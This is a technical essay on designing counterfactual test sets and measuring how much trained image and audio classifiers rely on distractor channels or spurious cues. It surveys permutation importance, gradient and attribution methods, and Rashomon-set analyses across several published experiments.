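A counterfactual test set contains held-out examples in which the builder has changed the distractor but not the relevant channel or the label. The builder can resample the distractor pictures at random, flip the cue so that every digit appears with another digit's garment, rescale the brightness, or blank the distractor channel. The builder should report the results alongside the same network's ordinary validation accuracy.

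Suppose the garment matches the digit in a share q of the validation images. If the network's accuracy is a₁ on matching images and a₂ on mismatched ones, then

validation accuracy = q·a₁ + (1 − q)·a₂.

With q = 0.99, a₁ = 99.5% and a₂ = 90%, the network that uses the clothing has a validation accuracy of 99.4%. A network that ignores the clothing and classifies 99.4% of the digits correctly would have the same validation accuracy. On the flipped test set, the first network gets 90% and the second still gets 99.4%.

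Flipping the cue on all 10,000 validation images gives the 90% figure a standard error of 0.3 points. Using only the mismatched images already in the validation set would give a standard error of 3 points, because there are only about 100 of them.

No single change catches every cue a network uses. Resampling or blanking the pictures never changes network B's answers, for example, and only rescaling exposes its use of brightness. Flipping suits a cue with a known wrong value, which random clothing lacks. Blanking can also make a network seem to rely on a cue it ignores. If the network never saw an empty channel in training, accuracy may fall because the blank is unfamiliar rather than because the cue is missing.

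*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes a recent test of this kind. The researchers took 5,000 MNIST images, kept 10% for testing, and stamped a watermark on every training image of a 6. In one test set, the watermark is again on every 6 and no other digit. In the other, it is on a random 20% of images from all classes. They trained five networks for each of three watermark designs. A network that labeled all watermarked images, and only those, as 6s and read every other digit perfectly would score 100% on the first test set. On the second, it would get about 90 watermarked non-sixes and 40 unmarked sixes wrong out of 500, for a score of 74%. Even total reliance on the watermark lowers accuracy by only about 26 points here because most of the images have no watermark and most are not sixes, so the size of the drop depends on the test set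 as well as on the network.

*Cluster Paths* (2025) adds a colour cue to both classes, with red patches on cats and blue patches on dogs. A network got 96.5% on the ordinary test set but 54%, close to guessing, when patch colour no longer predicted the animal, so it plainly used the patches. A control network trained without patches would show how well it could otherwise have learned to tell cats from dogs, which these two accuracies do not measure.

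### A line in the third channel

In their camera-glitch experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues used a distractor unrelated to the label. They added the same constant B to the pixels along the middle line of the third colour channel in every CIFAR-10 image. To keep the values between 0 and 1, they also added 4 to every pixel in that channel and divided by 9, which left only a faint copy of the photograph there. They trained ResNets with B at 0.2 or 1.0 and tested them with values from −4 to 4. Brightening the line at test time lowered a ResNet's accuracy by at least 27 points.

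Their explanation is that the line shares its channel with useful information. Let one input be s and another be s + b, where s = ±1 is the signal and b is constant during training. Weights of ½ on each input and an offset of −b/2 give the output ½s + ½(s + b) − b/2 = s, which is always right. Using both copies of the signal gives a shorter weight vector (length 0.71) than a weight of 1 on the clean input alone, but it also makes the output depend on b. If b later rises by more than 2, the output rises by more than 1 and the classifier gets every example with s = −1 wrong.

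A control experiment supports this explanation. When Nagarajan and colleagues removed the photograph from the third channel and left only the line, changing the line's brightness did not affect accuracy. The explanation may still be incomplete, because a faint copy of the signal should matter little. If the second copy in the example is only a ninth as strong, its weight falls to about 0.11. Nagarajan and colleagues call it remarkable that the networks gave the channel enough weight to make them fail.

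In the same experiment, networks were more robust to changes in brightness when the distractor varied during training, with a vertical line in half the images and a horizontal line in the other half. Gaussian noise at test time did not make the networks fail, so a test using only random noise would not have revealed that a single bright line could make them fail.

Both sets of networks were trained on images with the line, so the control tests the effect of putting the photograph in the same channel as the line. The experiment does not measure how accurate a network would be if trained on images without the line.

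### Changing only how often the cue matches

In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues gave their two-class MNIST task a second channel whose pixels were either all off or all on at a fixed brightness. They used each of 30,000 digits twice, once with the second channel matching the label and once with it contradicting the label. In this balanced set of 60,000 images, the channel carries no information about the label. They then added 270,000 repeats of matching images to make a skewed set of 330,000, with ten matching images for every contradicting one.

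Every image in the skewed set is also in the balanced set, so any difference between the trained networks comes from how often the cue matched the label (statistical skew). The networks were fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and were trained at cue brightnesses of 0.1 and 1.0. The tests changed the cue's brightness and also made the cue always match or always contradict the label. The networks trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy than those trained on the balanced set.

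The two conditions are not perfectly matched. If both networks made the usual 50 passes through their data, the one trained on the skewed set took 5.5 times as many training steps. According to the theory, extra steps slowly reduce reliance on the cue, so this difference should have made the effect look smaller than it is.

Nagarajan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coloured lines on CIFAR-10. They paired each of 5,000 photographs with all ten line patterns to make a balanced set of 50,000 images. To skew the set, they added 81 more copies of each of the 5,000 images whose pattern matched their class. Networks trained on the skewed set were again less robust. Overall accuracy was low in both conditions because there were only 5,000 different photographs, a drawback of balancing a set by repeating images.

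### Which of two cues a network uses

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built images that each showed one object, with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 image networks on sets where two of these features each perfectly predicted the label. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to recover each feature from its internal activations. When colour and shape were redundant, colour was easier to recover, and shape was easier to recover than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights.

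A feature can be recoverable from a network's activations even if the output doesn't depend on it. Hermann and Lampinen found that features unrelated to the label also stayed recoverable above chance after training. Their results on colour, shape and texture are therefore evidence of what networks represent, and only indirect evidence of what their outputs depend on.

They measured reliance directly in a simpler task with 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. Sixteen of the inputs contained an easy feature that a linear rule can extract, and the other 16 contained a hard one, the XOR of two inputs, which matched the label 90% of the time. They tested reliance on each feature with data in which the other no longer predicted the label. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

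Validation accuracy can help in this case. The supplementary material to *What shapes feature representations?* reports that the two features mismatched the label independently. Following the easy feature alone then gives 80% accuracy and following the hard one gives 90%, so validation accuracy would favour a network that had learned the hard feature. It cannot help if all the candidates came from the same training procedure and none learned the hard feature. The supplement also tracks training with the easy feature's accuracy at 65%. Networks learned that feature first and relied on it less as they learned the hard one, but never stopped relying on it entirely. The choice of checkpoint therefore changes how much the selected network relies on the easy feature.

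In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues separate two properties of a feature that such experiments tend to mix: predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generate two numbers for each example, a core feature and a less predictive shortcut, and embed both in a vector of 100 inputs. Multiplying one feature by a larger factor before embedding it makes it more available without changing its predictivity.

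The shortcut carries information here, so some use of it is correct. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier. They test both on a grid of 900 points that covers combinations of the two features, including rare ones, and score each one's reliance from −1 (decisions follow only the core feature) to +1 (only the shortcut). A network's shortcut bias is its score minus the optimal classifier's.

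In one of their settings, the core feature has a predictivity of 90%, the shortcut has 85%, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The best classifier weights the shortcut 0.41 times as heavily as the core feature, and its accuracy is 90.7%. Ignoring the shortcut gives 90.0%. Weighting both equally, which gives the shortcut about two and a half times its best weight, gives 90.2%. Ranking by validation accuracy would thus place a network that relies far too much on the shortcut slightly above one that ignores it.

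When the shortcut was scaled up 64 times relative to the core feature, networks in this setting had a clear shortcut bias. The bias grew with depth and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. Hermann and colleagues also derive the effect of nonlinearity theoretically for two-layer networks, using an approximation for wide networks.

They then turned the two features into pictures. The colour of a circle encoded the shortcut, and the colour of a square encoded the core feature. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger, even when it was less predictive than the square. In photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background. Varying only the correlation will therefore miss part of what determines reliance, so the distractor's size and scale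 need varying too.

### A cue in a handful of training images

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, asked how few examples a network needs to learn a cue. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small shape in the corner or random values across the whole image, to some training images of one target class. They altered between 0 and 5,000 images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which have 60,000 training images each, and between 0 and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. They trained five networks with different seeds in each condition.

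They measure the cue's effect as the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the target class by more than 0.1. Altering only one to three training images markedly raised this share for the strongest random pattern. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had more effect than small ones.

Accuracy on unaltered test images varied little across conditions, from 97.6% to 98.3% on MNIST, from 85.9% to 90.3% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 87.6% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues added the pattern to every test image outside the target class, and it fell further once the training set held about 10 to 100 altered images.

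Networks that had never seen the pattern also lost accuracy when it appeared at test time, especially if it was strong. Without this control, the whole drop would have seemed to come from the learned correlation. Part of the sensitivity may come from weights that training never updated, because the outermost pixels of MNIST images are black in almost every digit.

Rare cues can also matter in real photographs. Yang and colleagues removed one setting, such as autumn scenes, from a training set of photographs, then put back a few examples from one object class. Ten examples were enough to significantly increase wrong predictions of that class in five of nine trials.

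### A rule that switches channels

The simplest design uses the same relevant channel for every example, but the relevant channel can also vary between examples. Narayanan and Bergen (2026) built a three-channel MNIST task in which it varies, in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*. Each 56-by-56 image has four quadrants. Channel 1 shows one random digit in all four. Channel 2 shows an even digit and channel 3 an odd digit, both on the same randomly chosen side. The label is the even digit if that side is the right and the odd digit if it is the left.

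Channel 1 is therefore an independent distractor in every image, and either channel 2 or channel 3 is also a distractor. Narayanan and Bergen generated 12,000 images and kept 1,200 for testing. A standard network reached 93.7% accuracy. A prototype network, which classifies an image by its similarity to learned examples, reached 68.5% when its prototypes combined all three channels and 97.8% when each channel had its own. In the network with separate prototypes, most weights on channel 1's prototypes were close to zero, as they should be for a channel that is always a distractor.

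Channels 2 and 3 both show which side the digits are on, and the side reveals whether the label is even or odd. A network that read only channel 3 could be right on every left-side image and on one in five right-side images, for 60% overall. The channel-specific network did use position, since for the digit 5, the prototype that most often scored highest was an empty quadrant. The labelling rule allows this, but blanking channel 3 on a right-side image then removes a cue to position as well as an irrelevant digit. A fair counterfactual test would replace the digit with another odd digit in the same place.

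The three accuracies compare architectures on the same images. Narayanan and Bergen did not train a network without channel 1, so their results only suggest that the standard network's lower accuracy was related to irrelevant channels.

### Comparisons with and without the distractor

D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of matched networks in *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions*. They trained the same architectures with varying amounts of irrelevant input and numbers of training examples, and measured accuracy on held-out data with the same kind of irrelevant input. They summarized the results as data efficiency, the area under the curve of test accuracy against the number of training examples, scaled so that 1 means perfect accuracy at every training set size.

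In a task with 30 informative inputs, adding independent noise inputs lowered data efficiency. Redundant inputs (linear combinations of the informative ones) did no harm by themselves and offset some of the damage from the noise. MNIST digits surrounded by noise gave the same result. When D'Amario and colleagues placed digits on photographic backgrounds, convolutional networks showed a considerable gap in accuracy at 20 training examples per class, but their data efficiency hardly varied when measured only on larger training sets.

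They also trained a ResNet-18 to recognise dog breeds. Setting the background pixels to zero improved data efficiency, even with the dogs at their original positions and sizes. This is nearly a comparison of real photographs with and without their backgrounds, but a black background also gives the network the dog's exact outline, which may account for some of the gain.

D'Amario and colleagues show that irrelevant input can lower held-out accuracy when data are scarce. They did not test whether the networks stopped using the background once the accuracy gap closed, and accuracy can't answer that question after that point. They also used backgrounds and extra inputs as distractors, not separate image channels.

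Yang and colleagues trained networks with and without altered images, but they summarise ordinary accuracy as a range over all conditions instead of comparing the two. On Fashion-MNIST the standard deviation across networks was 1 point, which could hide a small rise or fall in accuracy caused by the cue. Other experiments offer only an indirect comparison. For example, *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) reports about 95% accuracy when one larger digit accompanies the small digit that sets the label and 90% when three do, but these figures don't show the accuracy with no distractor.

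| Study | Networks trained without the distractor | What the reported accuracies compare |
|---|---|---|
| D'Amario and colleagues | Yes | More and less irrelevant input, at several training-set sizes |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Ordinary and altered test images; ordinary accuracy only as a pooled range |
| Nagarajan and colleagues, line in third channel | No | The line with and without a photograph in its channel |
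| Nagarajan and colleagues, on/off channel | No | Balanced and 10:1 training sets |
| Hermann and Lampinen, 32-input task | No | Easy features of different predictivity |
| Narayanan and Bergen | No | Three architectures on the same images |

None of these studies puts a distractor in its own channel, trains matched networks with and without it, and reports ordinary and counterfactual accuracy for each pair. Yang and colleagues come closest, but their pattern overlaps the image. The missing experiment would take little compute on MNIST.

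### Design mistakes

The most damaging mistake is a distractor that leaks the label without the builder noticing. Nagarajan and colleagues leaked the label on purpose in a two-channel MNIST task. Each pixel of the second channel independently agreed with the label with a probability of 55% in one part of the training data and 60% in the other. A single pixel is almost useless for predicting the label, but a majority vote over all 784 is right about 99.8% of the time at 55%, and practically always at 60%. When every pixel in the second channel contradicted the label at test time, accuracy fell to 0.

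A sensible check is to train a classifier on the whole distractor channel alone and confirm that it does no better than chance. This check misses a distractor that is informative only in combination with the relevant channel, as with the two coin tosses that determine a label only together. Generating the distractor randomly, without using the label or the relevant image, prevents both problems.

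A distractor channel can also contain the relevant image. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green, choosing the tint independently of the animal. A bluish image had 95% of the original brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green, and a greenish image had the reverse. The sum of the two channels is always the original photograph. The difference, blue minus green, is 0.9 times the photograph in bluish images and −0.9 times it in greenish ones. When 0.1% of the training images are greenish, the difference is almost as reliable as the sum for classifying them. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test images were greenish, even though colour and label were unrelated. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

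The test is uninformative if the relevant channel is too easy. If the label is the direction of bold stripes, every network may score 100% with and without the distractor, and a network that uses the distractor photograph slightly may never change an answer because of it. If the relevant channel is too hard, the builder is testing the dataset rather than the networks. A practical target is a task that people can do without error and on which the control networks score slightly below 100%.

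Training with a single seed is risky because runs can differ a lot. In the experiments with small and large digits in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, some runs had test accuracy 10 or 20% below training accuracy, but most did not. An average over seeds can hide such differences. An average loss of 27 points could mean that every network lost 27, or that half lost 54 and half lost nothing. In the second case the builder could select a network that lost nothing, so the builder should report each seed's result as well as the mean.

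The last mistake is to alter the validation set along with the test set. If the builder removes the correlation from both and uses the validation set to choose checkpoints, the selection already favours networks that ignore the cue. The experiment then no longer shows what would happen to a developer with only ordinary validation data. Hermann and Lampinen kept the correlations between features the same in their image validation sets as in training, because many real validation sets come from the same distribution as the training data. But each validation image also had a non-target shape, colour or texture that did not appear in the training images. They chose checkpoints by accuracy on these images, which may have favoured networks that relied less on non-target features.

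## Measuring how much a trained network relies on each channel

Once a test set has a known distractor, the next step is to measure how much a given network uses it. The available measures can give completely different results, so it matters what each one compares. In the formulas below, f(r, d) is the network's output for relevant channel r and distractor d, y is the label, L is the loss, and E is an average over held-out examples.

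### Changing the channel

Permuting a channel means shuffling it among the examples, so that each example keeps its own r and y but receives another example's distractor, d′. A picture has to move as a whole, because shuffling it pixel by pixel would destroy it. Permutation importance is the resulting rise in loss:

E[L(y, f(r, d′))] − E[L(y, f(r, d))].

Fisher and colleagues' measure, model reliance, is the ratio of these two averages instead of their difference. They estimate the first average by giving each example every other example's distractor. With 10,000 images that takes about 100 million evaluations, so they also offer an estimate that needs fewer evaluations, which splits the data in half and swaps distractors between the halves.

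Blanking replaces the channel in every example with the same fixed value b, such as zeros or the average picture. The measure is again the change in loss, E[L(y, f(r, b))] − E[L(y, f(r, d))].

Two other measures use the network's outputs instead of its loss. For both, the tester replaces the distractor value d with a randomly drawn value d′. The output change is the average absolute difference in output, E|f(r, d′) − f(r, d)|, and the label-flip rate is the share of examples whose top answer changes. Neither measure needs labels, so a tester can compute both on unlabelled data from the setting where the network will be used. For the output change, f works best as the score before the network converts it to a probability, because a probability of 0.9999 barely changes even when the score does.

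All of these methods keep the network fixed, whereas retraining without the channel measures how useful the channel is in the data. Fisher and colleagues call the result of retraining "algorithm reliance". The two approaches can rank features differently. When Ewald and colleagues fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to 731 days of bicycle rentals, permutation and retraining ranked the most important features in different orders.

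### Gradients and attribution scores

The input gradient ∂f/∂dᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as pixel i of the distractor changes. Summing the absolute gradients over a channel's pixels gives one number per channel and requires a single backward pass through the network.

This number depends on the channel's units and size. Recording a sensor in units ten times as large shrinks its values tenfold and increases its gradient tenfold, although the sensor's effect on the output is the same. Multiplying each gradient by the standard deviation of its input corrects for this. In the earlier example of a distractor with 784 pixels, each with a weight of about 0.011, the combined effect on the score equals that of a single input with a weight of 0.3. The absolute gradients add up to 8.4 because they cannot cancel as the pixels' random contributions do. The square root of the sum of their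 squares is 0.3, which matches the combined effect.

An attribution method scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. Integrated gradients multiplies a feature's difference from a baseline value, usually zero, by the output's average gradient with respect to that feature along the straight line from the baseline input to the actual one. Feature ablation sets a feature to its baseline and measures how much the output drops. DeepLift passes differences from the baseline back through the network layer by layer. SHAP reveals the features one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders. For a linear function with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and ablation both give the weight times the input. A channel's score is the sum of the absolute scores of its features.

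### The permutation trap

Permutation importance has a blind spot exactly where the distractor is independent. Suppose d is independent of r and y jointly. Shuffling replaces it with a d′ that has the same distribution and is also independent of r and y. The triples (r, d, y) and (r, d′, y) therefore have the same joint distribution, and

E[L(y, f(r, d′))] = E[L(y, f(r, d))]

for every function f and every loss L. The expected permutation importance is zero and the model reliance is 1, however strongly the network uses the channel. Ewald and colleagues prove an equivalent result: if a feature is independent of the other features given the label, non-zero permutation importance implies that the feature is associated with the label.

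Network B, which added brightness to its score for "3", had a model reliance of 1 when the loss counted only wrong answers. The derivation shows that a more sensitive loss would not have revealed its use of brightness either. Permutation also fails to reveal a distractor that greatly lowers accuracy. In the Gaussian example, a classifier with a = 3 gets 82.9% of its answers right, compared with 99.87% for one that ignores x₂. Permuting x₂ leaves the first classifier's expected accuracy at 82.9%, because the shuffled noise is as harmful as the original.

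Output change can detect reliance that accuracy misses because it compares two outputs for the same example before averaging. For example, the classifier with a = 0.3 answers with the sign of the score x₁ + 0.3·x₂. Resampling x₂ changes the score by 0.34 on average, while a typical score is about 3 in size. This flips the answer on about 20 images in 10,000. Accuracy does not change because about ten of these go from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right.

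The flips will not cancel exactly in a finite test set. One shuffle of 10,000 images gives an accuracy change with a standard error of about 0.045 percentage points, and a tester could easily mistake this noise for a small effect. Permuting the distractor on the training set can cause a real but misleading rise in loss, because the network may have fitted chance correlations between the distractor and the label in that data.

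Blanking can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding a network's reliance on a channel. Setting x₂ to zero removes the noise, so accuracy rises by 0.07 points. Someone who looks only for a loss of accuracy could conclude that the network doesn't use x₂, when it does use the channel but doesn't need it.

### Four distractors, seven measures

The table shows the measures for x₂ in four classifiers that output the sign of a score. In the independent column, the score is x₁ + 0.3·x₂. In the spuriously correlated column, x₂ is the label plus unit noise and has its best weight, 1/3. In the redundant column, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and each has weight ½. The suppressor column uses the earlier example in which x₁ is signal plus interference, x₂ is the interference, and the score is x₁ − x₂. Accuracy losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

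| Measure applied to x₂ | Independent | Spuriously correlated | Redundant | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when permuted | 0 | 0.25 | 24.9 | 24.0 |
| Accuracy lost when set to zero | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0 | 15.9 |
| Mean score change when resampled | 0.34 | 0.54 | 1.78 | 1.13 |
| Answers flipped when resampled | 0.20% | 0.30% | 25% | 24% |
| Share of absolute gradient | 23% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
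| Share of integrated gradients | 7% | 11% | 50% | 41% |
| Accuracy lost after retraining without x₂ | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0 | 15.9 |

Two reasonable tests can give very different results for the redundant column. Permuting the copy lowers accuracy by 24.9 points, because half the time the substitute comes from the other class and contradicts x₁. Setting the copy to zero doesn't change accuracy, because it halves the score without changing its sign. Setting x₁ to zero instead would also leave accuracy unchanged. A tester who blanked one channel at a time would find both dispensable, although blanking both leaves the network with no information about the class.

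Blanking and retraining agree in every column, but only because these classifiers are linear and their inputs are centred on zero. Under those conditions, setting x₂ to zero leaves the best classifier that uses only x₁. In a deep network, the two methods can give very different results.

The two shares differ because the gradient share measures sensitivity to equal changes in the two inputs, while integrated gradients also counts how large the inputs are. Since x₁ usually lies about 3 from zero, integrated gradients makes x₂ look minor. The flip rate of 0.20% also doesn't show that about 17% of answers change if a replacement sensor multiplies x₂ by ten, as in the earlier example. Resampling from the values expected in use, including any wider range the equipment might produce, fixes this.

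### Finding the informative channel in a noisy input

No formula gives in advance how much a deep network relies on each channel, so researchers test attribution methods on constructed data. For *ChaosMining*, Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024) made audio clips with ten channels. The first channel holds a spoken command, one of 35 words, and the other nine hold either Gaussian noise or rainforest animal sounds. They trained each architecture five times on 84,843 clips and tested it on 9,981. For each attribution method, they added up the absolute scores in each channel and calculated the command channel's share of the total. If the scores were spread evenly, that share would be 0.10.

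| Network and distractor channels | Accuracy | Gradients | DeepLift | Integrated gradients | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, noise | 67.0% | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| LSTM, noise | 73.8% | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Convolutional, noise | 81.0% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Transformer, noise | 23.3% | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Recurrent, animals | 63.2% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
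| LSTM, animals | 76.1% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Convolutional, animals | 82.5% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Transformer, animals | 25.8% | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

Plain gradients ranked first in every row, took the least compute, and gave the most consistent results across examples. Shi and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients did worse because it starts from a zero baseline and passes through unrealistic inputs on the way to the real one. Loudness may also contribute, because integrated gradients multiplies by the input, and steady noise has a larger average amplitude than a short word surrounded by silence.

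The convolutional network was the most accurate with animal sounds, but 28% of its gradient fell on the nine distractor channels, compared with 19% for the LSTM (a recurrent network with a built-in memory). If gradients are a fair guide, choosing the more accurate of these two networks means choosing the one more sensitive to the distractors.

The image part of the benchmark places a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 photograph on a 224-by-224 background, where it covers 2% of the area. The network must classify the small photograph. The score, from 0 to 1, is the overlap between the photograph's true position and a box drawn around the highest-scoring pixels. These results use photographs of flowers as backgrounds.

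| Network and position of the small photograph | Accuracy | Gradients | DeepLift | Integrated gradients | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, centre | 85.6% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, centre | 87.7% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer), centre | 52.5% | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| DenseNet-121, random | 84.2% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50, random | 85.1% | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
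| ViT-B/16, random | 22.6% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With Gaussian backgrounds, ResNet-50 scored lower, at 83.2% accuracy in the centre and 82.1% at random positions. Two older networks, AlexNet and VGG13, did not learn the task in any condition and stayed at 10%.

Gradients usually did best here too, but ablation often beat them when the photograph was in the centre. Shi and colleagues suggest that ablation works better on structured backgrounds because it removes whole patches. Their seven-by-seven grid of 32-pixel patches probably helped as well, because the middle patch exactly covers a centred photograph. Ablation's advantage disappears when the photograph is placed at random positions, where it straddles several patches.

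A weakness of the whole benchmark is that it scores methods on whether they identify the informative channel or region, not the ones a network uses. If a network responds to the animal sounds, a method that correctly reports this gets a lower score. "Gradients did best" therefore means that they pointed most often to the useful input. In a separate test on mathematical functions with known derivatives and effects, integrated gradients estimated the true values more accurately than ablation, and ablation more accurately than gradients, even though gradients were better at picking out the relevant features.

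### Credit for suppressors

Suppressors show the same difference between which inputs are informative and which inputs a network uses. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the permutation importance of two inputs to a linear model, one of which is a suppressor. In the suppressor example in the table above, permuting x₂ raises the squared loss from 0 to 2, and permuting x₁ raises it from 0 to 4. x₂ therefore receives half as much importance as x₁, which contains the signal, even though x₂ on its own carries no information about the label.

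Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) looked for this effect in images in *XAI-TRIS*. Their 64-by-64 pictures contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures on a background, and the task is to sort the pictures into two classes. In one set, the background is white noise, so every pixel is independent. In another, they smoothed the noise so that pixels outside a figure are correlated with the noise underneath it, and a network can use those pixels to subtract that noise. They trained three architectures and applied sixteen attribution methods.

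The attribution methods usually assigned higher scores to the background when it was smooth. When the figures could move and rotate on a smooth background, a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network located them better than nearly all sixteen methods. Architectures with similar accuracy also produced very different attribution maps. With moving and rotating figures on a smooth background, the fully connected network was 99.5% accurate and the convolutional network was 100% accurate.

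Clark and colleagues count any score on the background as a false positive, because they require an important feature to be statistically associated with the label. That requirement suits questions about the data, but when the question is about the model, a score on a suppressor can be correct because the network's output depends on it. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a related distinction for watermarks. A network may use a watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the picture, in which case a high score on those pixels would not be evidence of a shortcut.

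A high reliance score does not by itself identify the kind of distractor. In the table, the redundant copy and the suppressor have nearly the same permutation scores. Training a classifier on x₂ alone distinguishes them, because the classifier predicts the label well when x₂ is the copy and no better than chance when x₂ is the suppressor.

### Pixels that are enough by themselves

A tester can also keep one channel, remove everything else, and measure how well the network still performs. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) apply a similar test to pixels. They look for a sufficient input subset, which is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in its answer above a threshold, such as 99%, when every other pixel is replaced by the average value. They find it by repeatedly masking the pixel whose loss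 reduces confidence least.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored 95.2% on full images and 94.8% on chosen subsets containing 5% of each image's pixels (about 51). Its confidence was slightly higher on the subsets. With a random 5% of pixels, it scored 10%, which is chance. Four people who looked at the chosen subsets classified 19.2% of them correctly.

A second ResNet-18, trained the same way from different starting weights, had only 25.8% accuracy on the subsets that the first classified with 94.8% accuracy. The two networks therefore respond to quite different parts of the same images, even though their validation accuracies are nearly the same.

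Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the subsets alone and got 95.0% accuracy on the corresponding subsets of test images. They conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. However, the search chooses pixels by their effect on the predicted class, so the positions of the surviving pixels may indicate that class even when their colours do not. Some of the new networks' accuracy could come from these positions.

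A network may also rely on more pixels than it needs. Even if 5% of the pixels are enough, it may still respond to the other 95% when they are present, just as it may use both copies of a redundant channel when either is enough alone. The experiment does show that high accuracy and high confidence do not require the network to use the object as a whole. Carter and colleagues found that the sufficient subsets grew when they averaged several networks, or when they randomly removed 20% of the input pixels in both training and testing. Removing pixels lowered the ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy by about one point but raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%.

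### The range of reliance among good models

Many networks besides the two trained ones would fit the data. Fisher and colleagues ask how little or how much a good model could rely on a channel. They choose a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. It is named after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses describe the same event differently. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest model reliance in this set.

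For example, suppose x has variance 1, both channels equal x, and the label is x plus noise of variance 0.1. The class contains the functions βx₁ + γx₂ with β and γ at least zero. The expected squared loss is 0.1 + (1 − β − γ)², so with ε = 0 the Rashomon set contains every function whose weights add up to 1. Permuting x₂ raises the loss of such a function by 2γ². The interval for permutation importance therefore runs from 0, when the function ignores x₂, to 2, when it uses only x₂. Expressed as a ratio of losses, model reliance runs from 1 to 21.

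The interval includes zero importance, so an equally good model does not need x₂. The interval does not show where a particular trained network lies within it. It also depends on the model class. If weights may be negative, β = −99 and γ = 100 also fit perfectly, and the importance of x₂ is 20,000.

Fisher and colleagues interpret the two ends of the interval separately. If even the highest reliance is low, a developer can discard the channel with little loss in performance. If the lowest reliance is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the channel. They applied this method to COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending, by studying the models that best reproduce its scores. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one well-fitting model in their class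 relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does.

The permutation trap also affects the interval. Every model has a reliance of exactly 1 on an independent distractor, so the interval shrinks to a point, which suggests that no good model uses the channel. Fisher and colleagues note that one can find the range of any other property over a Rashomon set, and output change is a natural choice. In the Gaussian example, every classifier with a value of a between −0.36 and 0.36 has an accuracy within 0.1 points of the best. Over this set, the mean output change when x₂ is resampled ranges from 0 to 0.40.

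Fisher and colleagues describe computing the exact interval for neural networks as an open problem. A developer can still train several networks, keep those within the tolerance and measure each one's reliance on the channel. The true interval for the measured data must be at least as wide as the range of these measurements.

A feature's importance can vary widely among models that perform almost equally well. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) measured permutation importance across near-optimal decision trees for one task, on a scale from 0 for an unimportant feature to 1 for the most important. For two of the features, the values covered the whole scale. The values also depended on the type of model. For one of these two features, most trees gave values near 0 or 1, whereas a set that mixed several types of model mostly gave values between 0.25 and 0.6.

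### Equal accuracy, different attributions

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied which source of randomness in training makes good networks differ. They trained 100 networks per setting, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the data or only dropout (randomly switching off units). They used fully connected networks on tabular data and ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

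Varying the starting weights often made accuracy vary more, so fewer networks fell within the tolerance, but those networks disagreed more about individual examples. Apicella and colleagues also compared attributions for examples on which two networks gave the same answer. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally agreed least about which features were most important, while on images the three sources of randomness differed less in their effects. The number of good networks a procedure produces is therefore a poor guide to how differently they behave.

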